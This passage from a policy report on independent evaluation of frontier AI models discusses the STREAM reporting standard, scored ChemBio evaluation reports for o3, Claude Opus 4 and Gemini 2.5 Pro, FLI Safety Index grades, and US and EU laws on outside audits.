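If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement instead. STREAM covers only reporting quality, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

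In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately before all three settled any differences, and the companies could then object.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The companies left out different things, so a report that combined the best practices of all three could have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

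Two of the omissions could have seriously misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picked a single correct answer. SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

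Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none stated what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for decisions, because readers can't tell whether any result would have led the company to call its model dangerous.

For these scores, Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, a small and favourable sample. The reports predate STREAM, so their scores can't show whether the standard has improved reporting. All three scorers had also helped write the standard. No one seems to have done similar scoring since.

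Other critics have complained about the same opacity. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached the top of every benchmark whose methods were public, while most of the other tests were described too poorly for anyone to know what they measured. Epoch AI thought that fear of helping attackers probably didn't fully explain the missing detail. Stein-Perlman (2025) made a broader criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, but admitted to not knowing how much the problem mattered. If companies don't use these tests to make decisions, better reports may not change much.

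Many developers publish no evaluation results that outsiders could criticise. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by the model's launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and some of the 857 may be minor variants that would not need separate tests.

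### Grades for outside testing

Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade the leading AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, collected up to 3 June. The grades for risk assessment, which covers internal tests as well as outside ones, were low:

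| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D- |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The panel praised OpenAI for the variety of its outside testers but found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay their testers, and other companies disclosed little about evaluators' independence or freedom to publish. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model. It told the institute that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so any danger to the company itself would already have arisen.

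One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". This is hard to reconcile with METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, unless the reviewer defined an audit much more strictly. The panel members also chose their own weights for the evidence, so small differences in grades mean little.

The index is more informative about what happens after a bad result. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, and xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. An evaluator could therefore prove that a model had crossed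 a company's own threshold without obliging the company to delay its release.

### Whether checks change public trust

McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 surveys in which both the public and experts widely supported evaluating frontier models and reporting the results clearly. But people who want companies to test their models may not have more confidence in a model that passes.

The closest experimental evidence concerns more ordinary uses of AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label for digital services. The label increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased concerns about privacy more than about how well the AI would perform. The researchers did not compare labels backed by good and bad audits, so they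 could not show whether better audits led to more trust.

Older evidence from the web suggests that a certification seal can be a poor guide to quality. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal was attractive to sites that needed to look respectable. A lenient AI auditor might attract clients for the same reason.

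Neither study involved a frontier model, a system card or a specialist evaluator such as METR. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups and show them the same system card with different descriptions of the outside check: no check, a week of black-box testing, or a three-month audit with white-box access. If the second and third groups trusted the model equally, people would be responding to the presence of an evaluator and not to the quality of its work. Until researchers have such results, the claim that audits will earn deserved public trust in AI is mostly a plausible guess.

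### What the laws require

Legal duties could make findings matter even to a company that would rather ignore them. The European Union, three American states and a group of members of Congress have taken different approaches.

| Law or bill | Testing it requires | Who picks the tester | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (duties apply since August 2025) | Outside evaluation for systemic risk, with two exceptions | The developer | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The developer should not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
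| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer, if it uses one | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | No automatic delay; fines for breaking the law |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Much the same as California | The developer, if it uses one | Much the same as California | No automatic delay; fines, with oversight by a new state office |
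| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | A yearly outside audit of compliance | The developer commissions the audit | A summary of the audit | Public disclosure, but no known power to block a release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | A new federal regulator would set up the system | Not settled until the bill passes | The government could block a dangerous model |

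The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the code must give outside evaluators enough time, information, computing power and access. That access can include the model's activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or study the evaluators' questions without permission.

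A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot in a field with few specialists.

SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can lawfully report that they took no part, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invents or exaggerates an evaluation risks a fine. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with the most duties under the law, since they all have revenue above $500 million a year.

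Illinois goes further by making outside audits compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and that it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These are compliance audits, so an auditor might check whether a company keeps to its rules without ever testing what the model can do. If those rules include a safety framework the company wrote itself, promising less would make the audit easier to pass.

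The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since its introduction on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. The original text, H.R. 9925, would have required audits, model cards and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

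*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill from Democrat Lori Trahan as it stood on 4 December. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, was still in talks with Trahan but had not formally joined the new version.

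Two rival proposals would give the government more control. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and would require models to meet federal standards. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly models improve.

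### Box-ticking and the withdrawal of access

Critics of mandatory audits worry that a law will produce paperwork instead of scrutiny. Power made this complaint about audits long before frontier AI. If a statute lists what auditors must check, cautious auditors have little reason to look beyond the list. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks and protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company facing a lawsuit might use a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful.

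Gujarat's old pollution rules support this objection. They made audits compulsory, but auditors hired by the plants left out most violations. Under Illinois's law, developers will likewise commission their own audits.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of American proposals, notes that test methods for AI are also still unsettled. A law that names a particular benchmark could force companies to keep running it long after models have learned to pass it.

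Supporters of mandates reply that a developer can withdraw voluntary access whenever it becomes inconvenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that outside evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which decide whether to take part and largely set the terms. The paper warns that if evaluators get used to those terms, people may come to see evaluation mainly as a service to developers.

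Voluntary disclosure has already shrunk in some cases. In late 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers more than five weeks with a model, and that the testers had finished before the model was widely used inside the company. In 2026, for the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so readers have no comparable account of its newer models. The retreat from earlier promises to pause is more serious, because those promises would have attached some consequence to a bad result.

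Legislators can limit box-ticking by regulating the relationship between developers and evaluators instead of the test. A law could guarantee access and the right to publish, have someone other than the developer assign the evaluator, and require a written answer to each serious finding. Evaluators could then keep changing their methods as models change. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, would also require records made at the time of each decision. Germer argued of the original FRONTIER Act that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. The records would also help outsiders work out whether a finding had influenced a launch, which the Belfer researchers often could not do.

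Most American commitments remain voluntary. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also set a target of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards on safety controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.
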